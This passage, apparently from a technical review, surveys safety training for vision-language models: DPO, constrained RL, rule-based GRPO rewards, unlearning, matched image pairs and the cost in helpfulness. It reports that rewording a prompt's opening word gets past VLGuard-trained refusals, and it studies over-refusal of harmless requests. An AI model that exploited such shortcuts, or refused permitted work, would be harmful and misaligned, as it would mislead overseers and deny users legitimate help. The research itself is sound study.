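| LLaVA-CoT, none | 84.8% | 72.3% | 27.0% | 51.7% |
| LLaVA-CoT, answers only | 28.6% | 6.7% | 67.7% | 54.0% |
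| LLaVA-CoT, reasoning and answers | 12.2% | 8.9% | 74.9% | 59.2% |

Most of the improvement remained without the reasoning. Adding it helped on FigStep and SIUO but made both models slightly worse on MM-SafetyBench, where longer reasoning sometimes led them to treat a harmful request as neutral. The answer-only versions tended to give bare refusals, so the reasoning may have improved answer quality more than these scores reflect.

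Lou and colleagues also judged the reasoning and the answer separately. After training on the full data, R1-Onevision still gave unsafe answers to 15.8% of FigStep prompts, and in nearly all those cases its reasoning was safe. Teaching a model to write a sound safety analysis evidently does not ensure that its answers will follow that analysis. The reasoning model VisionReasoner had the same problem with pointing requests.

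### How preference training works

Supervised fine-tuning uses only a good answer, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the contrast between the two answers in a preference pair. For an image $x$, a request $q$, a better answer $a^+$ and a worse answer $a^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(a^{+}\mid x,q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^{+}\mid x,q)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(a^{-}\mid x,q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^{-}\mid x,q)}\right]\right)$$

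This is Weng and colleagues' adversarial loss without the altered image and with the original model as the reference. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, the bracket is 0, and the loss is about 0.69 for every pair. If training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls only to 0.63, so the pair continues to change the model. Once the bracket reaches about 50, the pair has almost no further effect.

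The formula replaces a longer procedure in which developers first train a reward model to score answers, then train the VLM to produce high-scoring answers without moving far from the reference model. For a reward $r$, the best such VLM gives each answer a probability proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x,q)\,e^{r/\beta}$. Rearranging this gives the reward as $\beta \log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Subtracting one answer's reward from the other's cancels that term and leaves the expression inside $\sigma$, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

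Because only the difference counts, the loss can fall even when both answers become less likely, provided the worse one's likelihood falls further. In the mushroom example, a model could become less likely to give the frying instructions without becoming more likely to give the written warning. It might instead give a third answer that the pair doesn't cover.

### SPA-VL's preference pairs

*SPA-VL* contains 100,788 preference pairs, of which 93,258 are for training. The team collected about 32,000 training images across 53 kinds of harm and had Gemini models write three prompts for most images: an easy question, a harder question and a provocative statement. Twelve VLMs answered the prompts. For each prompt, the team picked two answers from models with different safety ratings, and GPT-4V chose the better one based on both harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged each pair twice, with the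 order swapped, to reduce bias toward the answer shown first.

An automatic classifier flagged 11.7% of the better answers as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the worse ones. So in many pairs both answers were safe, and GPT-4V presumably chose on helpfulness or small differences in tone. The better answers were also about a fifth longer on average, so a model might learn to write longer answers as well as safer ones.

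LLaVA-1.5-7B needed preference training on thousands of pairs to resist AdvBench's added phrase. The results with images followed a similar trend. The average ASR on MM-SafetyBench was 18.8% after 1,000 pairs, 4.5% after 5,000, 0.6% after 30,000 and 1.5% after 90,000. Safety had levelled off by 30,000, but the score on a helpfulness test rose further, from 45.7% to 50.6%.

Another experiment varied the models that supplied the answers, with about 10,000 pairs in each run.

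| Source of both answers | AdvBench with added phrase, ASR | MM-SafetyBench, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Three safest models | 65.4% | 9.7% |
| Five relatively safe models | 35.0% | 6.6% |
| Five least safe models | 60.8% | 6.7% |
| All twelve models | 6.5% | 2.5% |

Pairs from only the safest models worked badly, which fits the DPO formula. If both answers are safe, the model learns little about safety from comparing them. If both are unsafe, it learns to prefer the milder one. *SPA-VL* credits the diversity of the full set, but that set also had more pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. Training on pairs from one safe model and one unsafe model would show whether this contrast is enough without diversity.

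The last experiment varied the prompts instead. Training on easy questions alone gave an ASR of 24.0% on AdvBench with the added phrase, compared with 11.5% for harder questions, 5.0% for statements and 6.5% for a mixture. On MM-SafetyBench, the mixture had the lowest ASR, at 2.5%, while each single type was just under 4%. The rates of unsafe answers on SPA-VL's own harm test are harder to compare because the tables give both 6.1% and 0.4% for what appears to be the same mixed run.

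### Separate labels for safety and helpfulness

A judge who gives a single ranking has to trade safety against helpfulness, and the ranking doesn't record how. For the mushroom, a cautious judge might prefer the stock refusal to a long answer on cooking edible species, while another might prefer the long answer. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore labelled each pair twice in *Safe RLHF-V*, once for which answer was more helpful and once for which was safer. Their dataset, BeaverTails-V, covers 20 kinds of harm and grades the harm in harmful answers as minor, moderate or severe.

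Its safety scale runs from −3 to 3, with 0 or 1 for a basic refusal and 2 or 3 for a refusal with warnings and advice. Training on these labels therefore teaches a model that an explained refusal is safer than a bare one, even when neither contains anything harmful.

Ji and colleagues used the labels to train a helpfulness reward $R$ and a safety cost $C$. The VLM then learns to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit $b$:

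$$\min_{\mu \ge 0}\ \max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R - \mu\,(C - b)\big]$$

The weight $\mu$ rises when the model's answers exceed the limit, which makes safety count for more, and falls when they stay within it, which makes helpfulness count for more. Ji and colleagues report gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. These figures combine the effects of new data, new labels and a new training method, so they don't show what the separate labels contributed. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) has a similar limitation in its text-only comparison of single and separate labels, because each kind of label was used with a different training algorithm.

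In a more direct test, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO on versions of BeaverTails-V that, judging by their names, ranked the answers by safety, by helpfulness or by both (*Pragma-VL*). The share of safe answers on SIUO was 38.8% before training. It rose to 59.6% with the safety ranking and 51.2% with the combined ranking, but fell to 34.3% with the helpfulness ranking. Training on a dataset about harmful requests can therefore make a model less safe if the answers are ranked only by helpfulness.

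The safety ranking lowered the share of SIUO answers that GPT-4o judged effective, from 92.2% to 89.8% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 90.4% to 70.1% on LLaVA-1.5. BeaverTails-V is still in use. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) trains on about 30,000 of its pairs.

### Rewards from written rules

Reinforcement learning removes the need for a target answer. The model writes several answers, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *SafeGRPO* (CVPR 2026) uses rules that check whether the model identified the danger and then acted accordingly.

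Its dataset has 3,000 image-text pairs, mostly from VLGuard and SPA-VL, with 300 typographic examples added. GPT-5 rated the safety of each image, its text and the two combined from 0 to 10. The team kept only examples with clear scores and high confidence, which presumably removed many borderline cases.

During training, the model describes the image, labels the image, text and combination as safe or unsafe, and then answers. The reward is

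$$r = F\,(0.5\,T + 0.5\,B)$$

where $F$ is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 otherwise. The label score $T$ is 0 if the model misjudges the combination. If it judges the combination correctly, $T$ is 0.5, plus 0.25 each for the image and the text. The behaviour score $B$ is 1 only if the model judges the combination correctly and also refuses or helps as it should.

A model gets a reward of 1 if it recognises a harmful combination, labels everything correctly and refuses, but only 0.5 if it makes the same analysis and complies. This penalises the mismatch between safe reasoning and unsafe answers that Lou and colleagues found. Unnecessary refusals also reduce the reward by 0.5, so harmless examples matter as much as harmful ones. However, the behaviour check looks for words such as "sorry" and "unsafe", so it could misclassify a helpful answer with a safety warning as a refusal.

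Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compares the answers to the same prompt. The model writes eight, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \delta}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward, $s$ the standard deviation and $\delta$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If six answers earn 1 and two earn 0, the good ones have an advantage of about 0.58 and the bad ones −1.73. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the prompt has no effect apart from a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

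The team compared this method with supervised training on VLGuard and on Think in Safety, using Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Safety scores run from 0 to 100, and general ability is the average score on five benchmarks.

| Training | Target or reward | FigStep safety | SIUO safety | Harmless MOSSBench prompts refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4 | 86.5 | 21% | 78.0 |
| VLGuard | Refusals with reasons, helpful answers | 97.3 | 90.5 | 95% | 16.9 |
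| Think in Safety | Reasoning, then an answer | 98.3 | 88.8 | 64% | 52.0 |
| SafeGRPO | Rule-based rewards | 99.6 | 94.3 | 20% | 78.8 |

SafeGRPO was safest on both tests and did not increase over-refusal. The drop from 95% to 64% between the supervised runs suggests that reasoning in the target answers helps, but the runs also used different prompts. SafeGRPO changed the prompts, the training method and the instructions for structured reasoning, so we can't credit its lead to the rewards alone. *SafeGRPO* reports no results for the untrained model with those instructions.

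The training settings discussed earlier may also have weakened the VLGuard run. A fairer test would run supervised training on the same 3,000 prompts, with the model's own highest-scoring answers as targets.

### Learned rewards

A written rule can detect whether the model refused, but not whether an explanation is useful. Wen and colleagues instead trained a reward model to judge this. They started from datasets such as BeaverTails-V, collected new answers from six VLMs, and had GPT-4o score each answer from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. GPT-4o also weighted the two scores separately for each prompt.

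Suppose a detailed but risky answer scores 1 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores −1 and 2. If only helpfulness counts, the detailed answer wins by 1 to −1. With equal weights, the refusal wins by 0.5 to −0.5. Varying the weights by question can therefore rank the same two answers differently for a harmless question and a sensitive one, which a fixed weight for the whole dataset cannot do.

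Keeping the scores separate also made the reward model more accurate. When it learned both scores along with their weighted total, it ranked 96.3% of clearly different pairs correctly, compared with 79.1% when it learned a single score. GPT-4o supplied the labels for this check too, so the figures measure agreement with GPT-4o rather than with people.

Before GRPO, the complete method, Pragma-VL, also trains the image encoder to group pictures by severity of risk and fine-tunes the VLM on examples that include questions about what is dangerous in a picture. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All the trained versions used Wen and colleagues' data, but only Pragma-VL included every step.

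| Training | MM-SafetyBench ASR | SIUO safe | SIUO effective | Helpfulness win rate on SPA-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 38.8% | 92.2% | 50.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.1% | 49.4% | 93.3% | 63.6% |
| DPO | 36.8% | 59.0% | 91.6% | 52.5% |
| Safe RLHF-V, reproduced | 43.2% | 55.9% | 95.7% | 45.1% |
| GRPO only | 38.8% | 59.9% | 94.6% | 67.6% |
| Pragma-VL, complete | 31.7% | 63.5% | 95.2% | 87.2% |

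Comparing DPO with GRPO alone is the most informative about the training signal. The two were about equally safe on these tests, but GRPO produced more helpful answers. DPO also reduced the score on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, from 67.8% to 52.4%, while supervised fine-tuning left it at 66.5% and the complete method at 67.2%. The complete method may have preserved this ability because its reinforcement learning included general tasks.

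The complete method's lead over GRPO alone comes from the earlier training steps, not from a better reward. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the safety and helpfulness tests, so the models may partly have learned its preferences. The best version still had an ASR of 31.7% on MM-SafetyBench, far above the 0.5% that Ding and colleagues report for InternVL2.5-8B after MIS training. Their judge, Llama Guard 3, gave InternVL an ASR of only 15.6% before that training, so much of the gap may come from differences between the models and judges.

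## Matched harmful and harmless examples, and the shortcuts models learn

Even a good target answer can teach a model the wrong lesson if a trivial feature of the prompt predicts that answer. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, in which the feature goes together with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes a request harmful. The table sorts an invented training set of 100 prompts by opening word.

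| Opening word | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Share" | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| "Which" | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Any other | 15 | 5 | 75% |

A model could get 90 of the 100 prompts right by answering those that open with "Which" and refusing the rest, using only the first word and ignoring the picture. Once the model has learned this rule, it already assigns most of the refusals a high probability, so their loss is small and the model learns little from them about harmful content. A test set with the same wording patterns wouldn't expose the rule, because the model would score about 90% there too. But the model would refuse to "share the name of this flower", and it would answer a harmful request that happened to open with "Which".

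### Opening words in VLGuard and SPA-VL

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in real safety data. In VLGuard, more than 80% of the harmless prompts start with the same question word, while every prompt that starts with "Share" is harmful. GPT-4V wrote all of these prompts, which may explain why they are so uniform. In SPA-VL, most prompts start with that same question word, but the responses to them include both refusals and ordinary answers.

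To find out whether models rely on such words, the team tested versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on VLGuard. They reworded the harmful test prompts to open with a word that the training data links to helpful answers, and the harmless ones to open with "Share". They reworded each harmless prompt once and each harmful prompt three times, counting an attack as successful if any of the three versions worked.

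| Training | ASR, original wording | ASR, reworded (three attempts) | Harmless prompts refused, original wording | Harmless prompts refused, reworded (one attempt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.25% | 90.27% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.23% | 54.98% | 4.48% | 91.76% |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.23% | 46.83% | 2.69% | 90.83% |

Rewording harmless prompts had no effect on the untuned model, so the jump to over 90% must come from the safety training. One example is the harmless request "Share the drink type in the image".

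The result for harmful prompts is harder to interpret, because the untuned model also complied more often after rewording. Part of that rise comes from having three attempts, and part may come from softer wording. The judge, a Qwen2.5-VL model, checked whether an answer was detailed and addressed the question and the picture, not whether it was harmful, so if a rewording made a request milder, a harmless reply would still count as a successful attack.

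Two checks suggest that the opening word itself is the cue. Rewordings without it remained ineffective, and hiding it from the model sharply raised the probability of a refusal. Adding noise or blur to the pictures hardly changed the results, which is consistent with a cue in the text.

On a single attempt, the ASR for mixed training was 24.66%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in three would be

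$$1-(1-0.2466)^3 \approx 0.57$$

which is close to the measured 54.98%. For post-hoc training, the single-attempt rate of 25.34% predicts 58%, well above the measured 46.83%, so some prompts were probably much easier to reword successfully than others. The paper also gives a single-attempt rate of 29% for what appears to be the same mixed model, which would predict 64%. With more rewordings, the measured rate approached 90%.

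The weakness extended beyond VLGuard's own prompts. After mixed training, rewording raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.6% to 48.8% on MM-SafetyBench and from 0% to 20% on FigStep. The perfect FigStep scores after VLGuard training therefore depend partly on the wording of the typed request. Appending an optimised string raised the ASR on VLGuard to only 5.54%, but this was not a very strong attack because the string was optimised on a single prompt and on the untuned model.

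The question word that VLGuard links to helpful answers made a model trained on SPA-VL's preference data refuse about 79% of harmless prompts, up from 39%. An opening word that is rare in SPA-VL raised the model's attack success rate on one attempt from about 12% to nearly 30%. The same word can have opposite effects after training on different datasets, which is good evidence that the data causes them. All these models are versions of LLaVA-1.5 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, so newer and larger models may behave differently.

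### Unlearning without refusals

Chen and colleagues propose dropping the refusals, so that the model has no fixed response to attach to an opening word. They adapted two unlearning methods from text models. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) takes a harmful prompt joined to a harmful answer, and pushes the model's internal vectors for it towards a random target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,v \big\rVert^2$$

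Here $x$ is the harmful example, $M_\theta(x)$ is its vectors at a few early layers, $v$ is a random vector, and $c$ is a number that sets the target's length. After training, the later layers receive something close to noise instead of the harmful content.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) instead makes a harmful example less likely than it was under the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

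At $\beta = 0.6$, the setting they used, the loss on an example starts at 2.31 and falls to about 0.05 once the example's probability is a thousandth of its original value. Training then lowers the probability less and less strongly, unlike in simpler forms of unlearning. Both methods also train on harmless examples with helpful answers and penalise drift from the original model on those examples.

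The table compares the results with mixed training on VLGuard. The last two columns show how the models responded to harmful prompts in their original wording.

| Training | ASR, original wording | ASR, reworded (three attempts) | Harmless prompts refused, reworded | Refusals of harmful prompts | Irrelevant answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.23% | 54.98% | 91.76% | 99.77% | 0% |
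| NPO | 2.49% | 12.92% | 11.69% | 51.09% | 46.42% |
| RMU | 1.29% | 10.18% | 7.56% | 4.75% | 93.96% |

Both unlearned models were far more stable under rewording, but the RMU model rarely refused. The judge classed about 94% of its answers to harmful prompts as irrelevant, a category that includes vague, badly written and nonsensical text. Such answers do not help anyone commit a crime, but a person who hints at suicide would get neither help nor a warning, which is a serious fault in a conversational model.

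The irrelevant answers also make the over-refusal figure of 7.56% hard to trust. It counts only refusals, so it would miss any nonsense answers the RMU model gave to reworded harmless prompts. The model's accuracy on VQAv2, a set of ordinary questions about pictures, fell only from 78.5% to 77.0%, so the damage is not general, though ordinary questions would not reveal this fault.

Unlearning does not remove the spurious correlation from the data either. A developer still has to sort prompts into those the model should forget and those it should keep answering, and the opening word still predicts which group a prompt belongs to. This may be why rewording raised the ASR of the unlearned models at all. A more direct remedy would be to rewrite VLGuard's prompts so that each opening word is equally common among harmful and harmless ones. This would also test the explanation better than unlearning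 does, but Chen and colleagues did not train on such a version.

### Matched pairs

Matched pairs go further than balancing single words. A matched pair is two training examples that share an image or a question but have opposite labels. If every question appears once with a safe image and once with an unsafe one, a rule based only on the question gives both examples the same label and is right exactly half the time. The same holds for a rule based only on the image when every image appears with both a harmful and a harmless question.

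| Design | Cannot predict the label | Can still predict the label |
|---|---|---|
| One image, two questions | Anything in the image | Subject and wording of the question |
| One question, two images | Anything in the question | Content, style and file size of the image |

About half of VLGuard's images come with two questions, one harmless and one harmful. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* includes an example with a picture of a beer. The harmless question asks for the brand, and the harmful one asks for help with fake identity documents to buy alcohol. A model can't use the picture to tell these questions apart, but the text is enough, because the request for fake documents is harmful whatever the image shows. The harmful and harmless questions also open with different words, which a model could still use as a shortcut.

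A question can instead be harmful only in combination with the picture. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,400 examples, pairing each of 700 photographs with one question of this kind and one harmless question. The fine-tuned model reached 69.5% safe answers on SIUO with 7.0% over-refusal, while Pragma-VL reached 61.1% safe answers with 42.3% over-refusal.

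### One question with two images

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, kept the question fixed and changed the picture. For example, a request for help planning an event like the one shown is harmless with a picture of a street parade but harmful with a picture of a riot. A large VLM wrote the questions, and the team dropped any that looked harmful from the text alone. An image-editing model then altered each picture so that the same question would get the opposite label. Three other models voted on the labels, and the team kept a pair only if one version was voted safe and the other unsafe. The resulting 10,115 pairs supply 20,230 of the dataset's 53,101 examples (38%).

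They trained on these pairs with a preference loss that compares two images instead of two answers. For a question $q$, an answer $a$ that suits image $x$, and the contrasting image $x'$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(a\mid x,q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x,q)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(a\mid x',q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x',q)}\right]\right)$$

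Suppose $a$ is a refusal and $x$ shows the riot. If training doubles the probability of the refusal with both pictures, the two logarithms rise equally and the loss stays the same. The loss falls only if the ratio of the refusal's probability with the riot to its probability with the parade increases. Learning to refuse certain wordings, or to refuse whenever there is a picture, therefore cannot reduce this loss.

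To compare datasets, the team took one fine-tuned model and trained it further on preference data from either ContraSafe-VL or one of four other collections. Qwen2-VL-7B trained on ContraSafe-VL gave an average of 96.9% safe answers on eight tests, compared with 95.5% for the best alternative. The gap was larger on VLSBench (96.5% against 92.4%), where image pairs should help most because the text does not reveal the harm.

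Removing the pairs and their loss gave a worse balance between safety and over-refusal. But this also removed over a third of the data, and dataset size has some effect by itself, since over-refusal was 8.5% with 30,000 examples and 6.3% with the full set. A better control kept the pairs but replaced each contrasting picture with a random crop of the original. The balance was still worse than with the contrasting pictures, so the content of the second picture evidently matters, not just the number of examples or the extra loss.

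The evidence still has gaps. Two of the three models that voted on the training labels also scored the tests, so the trained models may partly have learned those two models' preferences. Wu and colleagues also did not use a test set of matched pairs, which would have been the most direct check of whether the model had learned what the pairs teach. *VSCBench* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides one such set, with 3,600 image-text pairs that look or read alike but differ in safety.

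### Shortcuts in the images

Using the same question for both examples in a pair moves the risk of shortcuts to the images. In MSSBench's chat examples, the unsafe pictures are larger than the safe ones, which Barrios and Barrios attribute to their sources. The safe pictures are photographs from COCO, a standard research collection, and the unsafe ones come from web searches. The models they tested apparently did not use picture size as a clue, since giving every picture the same dimensions barely changed the results for the two that ranked scenes best. But those models had not trained on MSSBench, and training on pairs with such a flaw could teach a model to refuse large pictures.

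Image editing can create a similar shortcut. If every safe picture were an edited version of an unsafe one, a model could learn to answer whenever it detected traces of editing. Wu and colleagues therefore edited some pictures from unsafe to safe and others from safe to unsafe. This keeps traces of editing from predicting whether a picture is safe, as long as neither direction is much more common than the other.

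Models can also learn which picture in a pair is more dangerous without learning how dangerous a picture must be to count as unsafe. On MSSBench's 600 chat pairs, Barrios and Barrios found that Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe scene the higher danger score 88.0% of the time, but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0% of pairs. The loss on image pairs depends only on a difference between two pictures, so it could improve the ranking while the model still answers both requests. Ordinary preference pairs, which Wu and colleagues used alongside this loss, are still necessary to teach the model when to refuse.

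Models also tend to rely on the text when they can. Barrios and Barrios tested fourteen open models on 150 MSSBench pairs of simulated household scenes with identical requests, and all fourteen ranked the scenes little better than chance. When the two requests differed, ten of the fourteen did better without the pictures. Most of the models did use real photographs, so they are not completely unable to see danger.

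### HoliSafe's combinations of safe and unsafe inputs

Some datasets aim to cover every combination of safe and unsafe inputs, with less attention to matching harmful and harmless examples. *HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,689 images, about a third of them generated, with questions and answers written by GPT-4o. Safe images come with harmless questions, openly harmful ones, and innocent-looking ones that become harmful when combined with the image. Unsafe images come with openly harmful questions and innocent-looking ones. The dataset has 14,246 image-text pairs, 10,215 for training and the rest for testing.

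The team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the HoliSafe data and ordinary examples, and called the result SafeLLaVA. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) on the HoliSafe test, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Input | No safety training | VLGuard | SPA-VL | SafeLLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe image, unsafe text | 78.6% | 20.2% | 19.1% | 0.1% |
| Safe image, unsafe text | 75.9% | 27.8% | 18.6% | 0.7% |
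| Unsafe image, safe text | 70.9% | 63.7% | 68.8% | 22.3% |
| Safe image and text, unsafe together | 91.2% | 47.9% | 55.4% | 12.1% |
| Average | 79.1% | 39.9% | 40.5% | 8.8% |

Training on VLGuard or SPA-VL helped most when the text was openly harmful and did almost nothing for unsafe images with innocent text, a combination that Lee and colleagues say neither dataset covers. SafeLLaVA, which was trained on every combination of image and text, did better on all of them but was still weakest on unsafe images with innocent text.

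The HoliSafe test resembles its training data, so results on other tests are more informative. SafeLLaVA gave safe answers to 60.5% of SIUO, compared with 43.1% for the VLGuard model, and to 69.8% of VLSBench, compared with 21.3%. The data may not explain all of these large gains, because SafeLLaVA also has a small classifier, trained together with the rest of the model, that labels harmful images. The team varied the classifier's size but reported no model trained on HoliSafe without it. HoliSafe is also more than three times the size of VLGuard.

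Covering all the combinations still leaves shortcuts. In HoliSafe, an unsafe picture never comes with a request that the model should fulfil, so the picture alone is enough to predict a refusal. A model trained this way might decline to help a teacher explain a photograph of a war. When the picture is safe, the wording of the question could also be enough to predict whether the model should refuse. On HoliSafe cases that share a picture, seven of the fourteen models in Barrios and Barrios' audit ranked the unsafe request above the safe one more reliably without the picture than with it.

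### Why removing VLGuard's pairs changed so little

These results seem to conflict with those of another paper. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* found that removing VLGuard's paired harmless answers changed little on standard tests. This is good evidence that the pairs do not produce VLGuard's high scores. It is weaker evidence on whether better pairs would help, because VLGuard's two questions about a picture differ in subject and wording as well as in harm. A model that tells the questions apart by their opening words learns nothing from their sharing a picture.

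The tests also could not have detected such a shortcut. The VLGuard models in Chen and colleagues' study had perfect FigStep scores too, until the prompts were reworded. Removing the pairs might have made models more or less dependent on wording without changing the scores.

The evidence is stronger for pairs that share a question, mainly because of the control with cropped pictures, but these pairs take a lot of work to make and check. A developer can check an existing dataset for shortcuts in wording in a few minutes by counting the opening words of the harmful and harmless prompts. An opening word that appears in only one group is a reason to rewrite some prompts before training.

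## What safety data costs in helpfulness

Safety training can make a VLM refuse harmless requests or answer them less well. If a user photographs a blunt kitchen knife and asks how to sharpen it, the model may refuse because the picture shows a knife, or it may give a worse answer than before safety training, for example by misjudging the type of blade. Tests of general ability detect the drop in answer quality but often miss the unnecessary refusals.

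### VLGuard with and without ordinary examples

Zong and colleagues measured both losses in helpfulness in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They trained one version on VLGuard alone, one on VLGuard plus 5,000 examples from LLaVA's instruction data, and one on VLGuard plus 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a text-only instruction dataset.

| Training data | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful XSTest questions answered | Difference | ScienceQA and VizWiz average |
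|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 91.2% | 26.5% | 64.7 | 61.4 |
| VLGuard alone | 41.6% | 0% | 41.6 | 61.6 |
| VLGuard and LLaVA data | 80.8% | 6.0% | 74.8 | 62.8 |
| VLGuard and Alpaca | 81.1% | 8.5% | 72.6 | 61.5 |

After training on VLGuard alone, the model answered 104 of the 250 harmless questions, down from 228. Adding either set of ordinary examples raised this to just over 200. The model also went back to answering 12 to 17 of the 200 harmful questions, compared with 53 before safety training. The gap between the answer rates for harmless and harmful questions was wider than before training, so the mixed data probably improved the model's judgement as well as making it more cautious.

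Text-only examples worked surprisingly well on XSTest, matching LLaVA's, but XSTest is also text only. In the Alpaca run, every picture in the training data came with at least one refusal, which could make a model more likely to refuse requests with any picture. The stable accuracy on ScienceQA and VizWiz suggests that it did not refuse ordinary pictures, but checking this for harmless pictures that look dangerous would require a test such as MOSSBench. Zong and colleagues also didn't vary the number of ordinary examples, so 5,000 may be more than necessary or too few.

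Three human evaluators also compared each model's answers from before and after training on harmless VLGuard prompts, without knowing which were which. Across six trained models, they preferred the new answer 42% to 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With only 30 prompts per model, this rules out a large decline in quality but not a small one.

An average over several tests can also hide a loss. HoliSafe trained six VLMs on its dataset and compared their averages on four general tests before and after training. The changes ranged from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 1.2. But Gemma 3 27B fell from 52.6% to 47.7% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, and a gain on VizWiz offset much of that drop in its average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 4.2 points on MMStar, while the two LLaVA models lost at most 0.7 points on any test. One possible reason for the difference is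 that the ordinary examples in the mix came from LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, whose answers may be worse than those the newer models would have given.

### The share of ordinary data in HoliSafe

HoliSafe also varied the amount of ordinary data. To the 10,215 HoliSafe training examples, it added between 0 and 15,000 examples without refusals from LLaVA's instruction data. The table gives the results for SafeLLaVA-7B on HoliSafe's own test, with refusals detected by phrase matching.

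| Ordinary examples added | Share of the training mix | ASR | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.4% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 33% | 14.1% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| 15,000 | 59% | 19.2% | 0.1% |

Lee and colleagues chose 10,000, which makes the mix about half ordinary data. Refusals made up somewhat less than half of the mix, because the team also wrote harmless questions with helpful answers for HoliSafe's safe images.

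More ordinary data raised the attack success rate even though the number of safety examples stayed the same. This fits the training objective, because adding ordinary data to a pooled mix increases the weight $\lambda$ on helpful answers, here from 0 to about 1.5.

The refusal rates on harmless prompts are suspiciously low. A model trained on HoliSafe with no added data refused only 1.0% of them, while the model trained on VLGuard alone refused 58.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. HoliSafe's harmless examples may have helped, but the HoliSafe model's test prompts also came from the same source as its training prompts, and Barrios and Barrios found that much of the safety label can be predicted from the wording of HoliSafe's requests. Ordinary data might matter far more on borderline prompts from another source. The experiment is good evidence that the two error rates move in opposite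 directions, but it only weakly supports using half as the share for other datasets.

### Where the harmless examples come from

Random instruction examples are the easiest benign data to obtain, but they seldom resemble the prompts that a safety-trained model wrongly refuses. A harmful request such as "How do I remove a tracker from a stolen phone without leaving a trace?" contains phrases that also occur in harmless requests. If those phrases appear in training only with refusals, the model may learn to refuse a question about removing a sticker without leaving a trace. Thousands of examples about recipes and geography would do little to correct this, because few of them would contain those phrases.

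*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested this on text-only models. The method finds phrases in the harmful training prompts that can trigger refusals and generates harmless requests around them. Training on just 248 of these requests balanced safety and over-refusal better than training on about 22,000 general Alpaca examples, which consistently left the models refusing too much. Alpaca seemed to work well in Zong and colleagues' experiment, although about a fifth of the harmless XSTest questions still went unanswered.

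For VLMs, borderline examples also need suitable pictures. Shayegani and colleagues made some by adding a sentence of context to a question that would otherwise invite a stereotype. For example, "Who is the researcher?" has no fair answer when a photograph just shows two people, but it does once the prompt states that the person on the left holds a doctorate and leads a research project. The picture and the question stay the same, so the model has to use the added fact to decide whether to answer.

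The model being trained generated the target answers for these examples. It already assigns such answers a high probability, so their loss is small and training on them changes its style and skills very little. If a model assigns each token of its own answer a probability of 0.8, the average loss per token is 0.22. If it assigns each token of another writer's answer a probability of 0.3, the average loss is 1.20, and much of the resulting change is unrelated to safety. Training on their own answers may be why the fine-tuned models kept their ability to locate objects.

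When Shayegani and colleagues built training data from a model's own answers, they kept only the responses that did not refuse. This removed the harmless prompts that the model already declined, which are the ones where it most needs correction. Such data can limit new over-refusal but probably can't correct existing over-refusal, and refusals on MOSSBench did rise. Developers could have a stronger model or a person write answers to the removed prompts.

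Gupta and colleagues also trained a text model on its own answers to harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, but this undid only part of the over-refusal that adversarial training had caused. None of these studies compares random examples, borderline prompts and self-written answers in one VLM trained on the same refusals. The results so far favour borderline prompts that resemble the harmful ones in subject, wording and form of answer, with some ordinary examples to protect skills that the safety data doesn't use.

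### Describing a picture of harmful text

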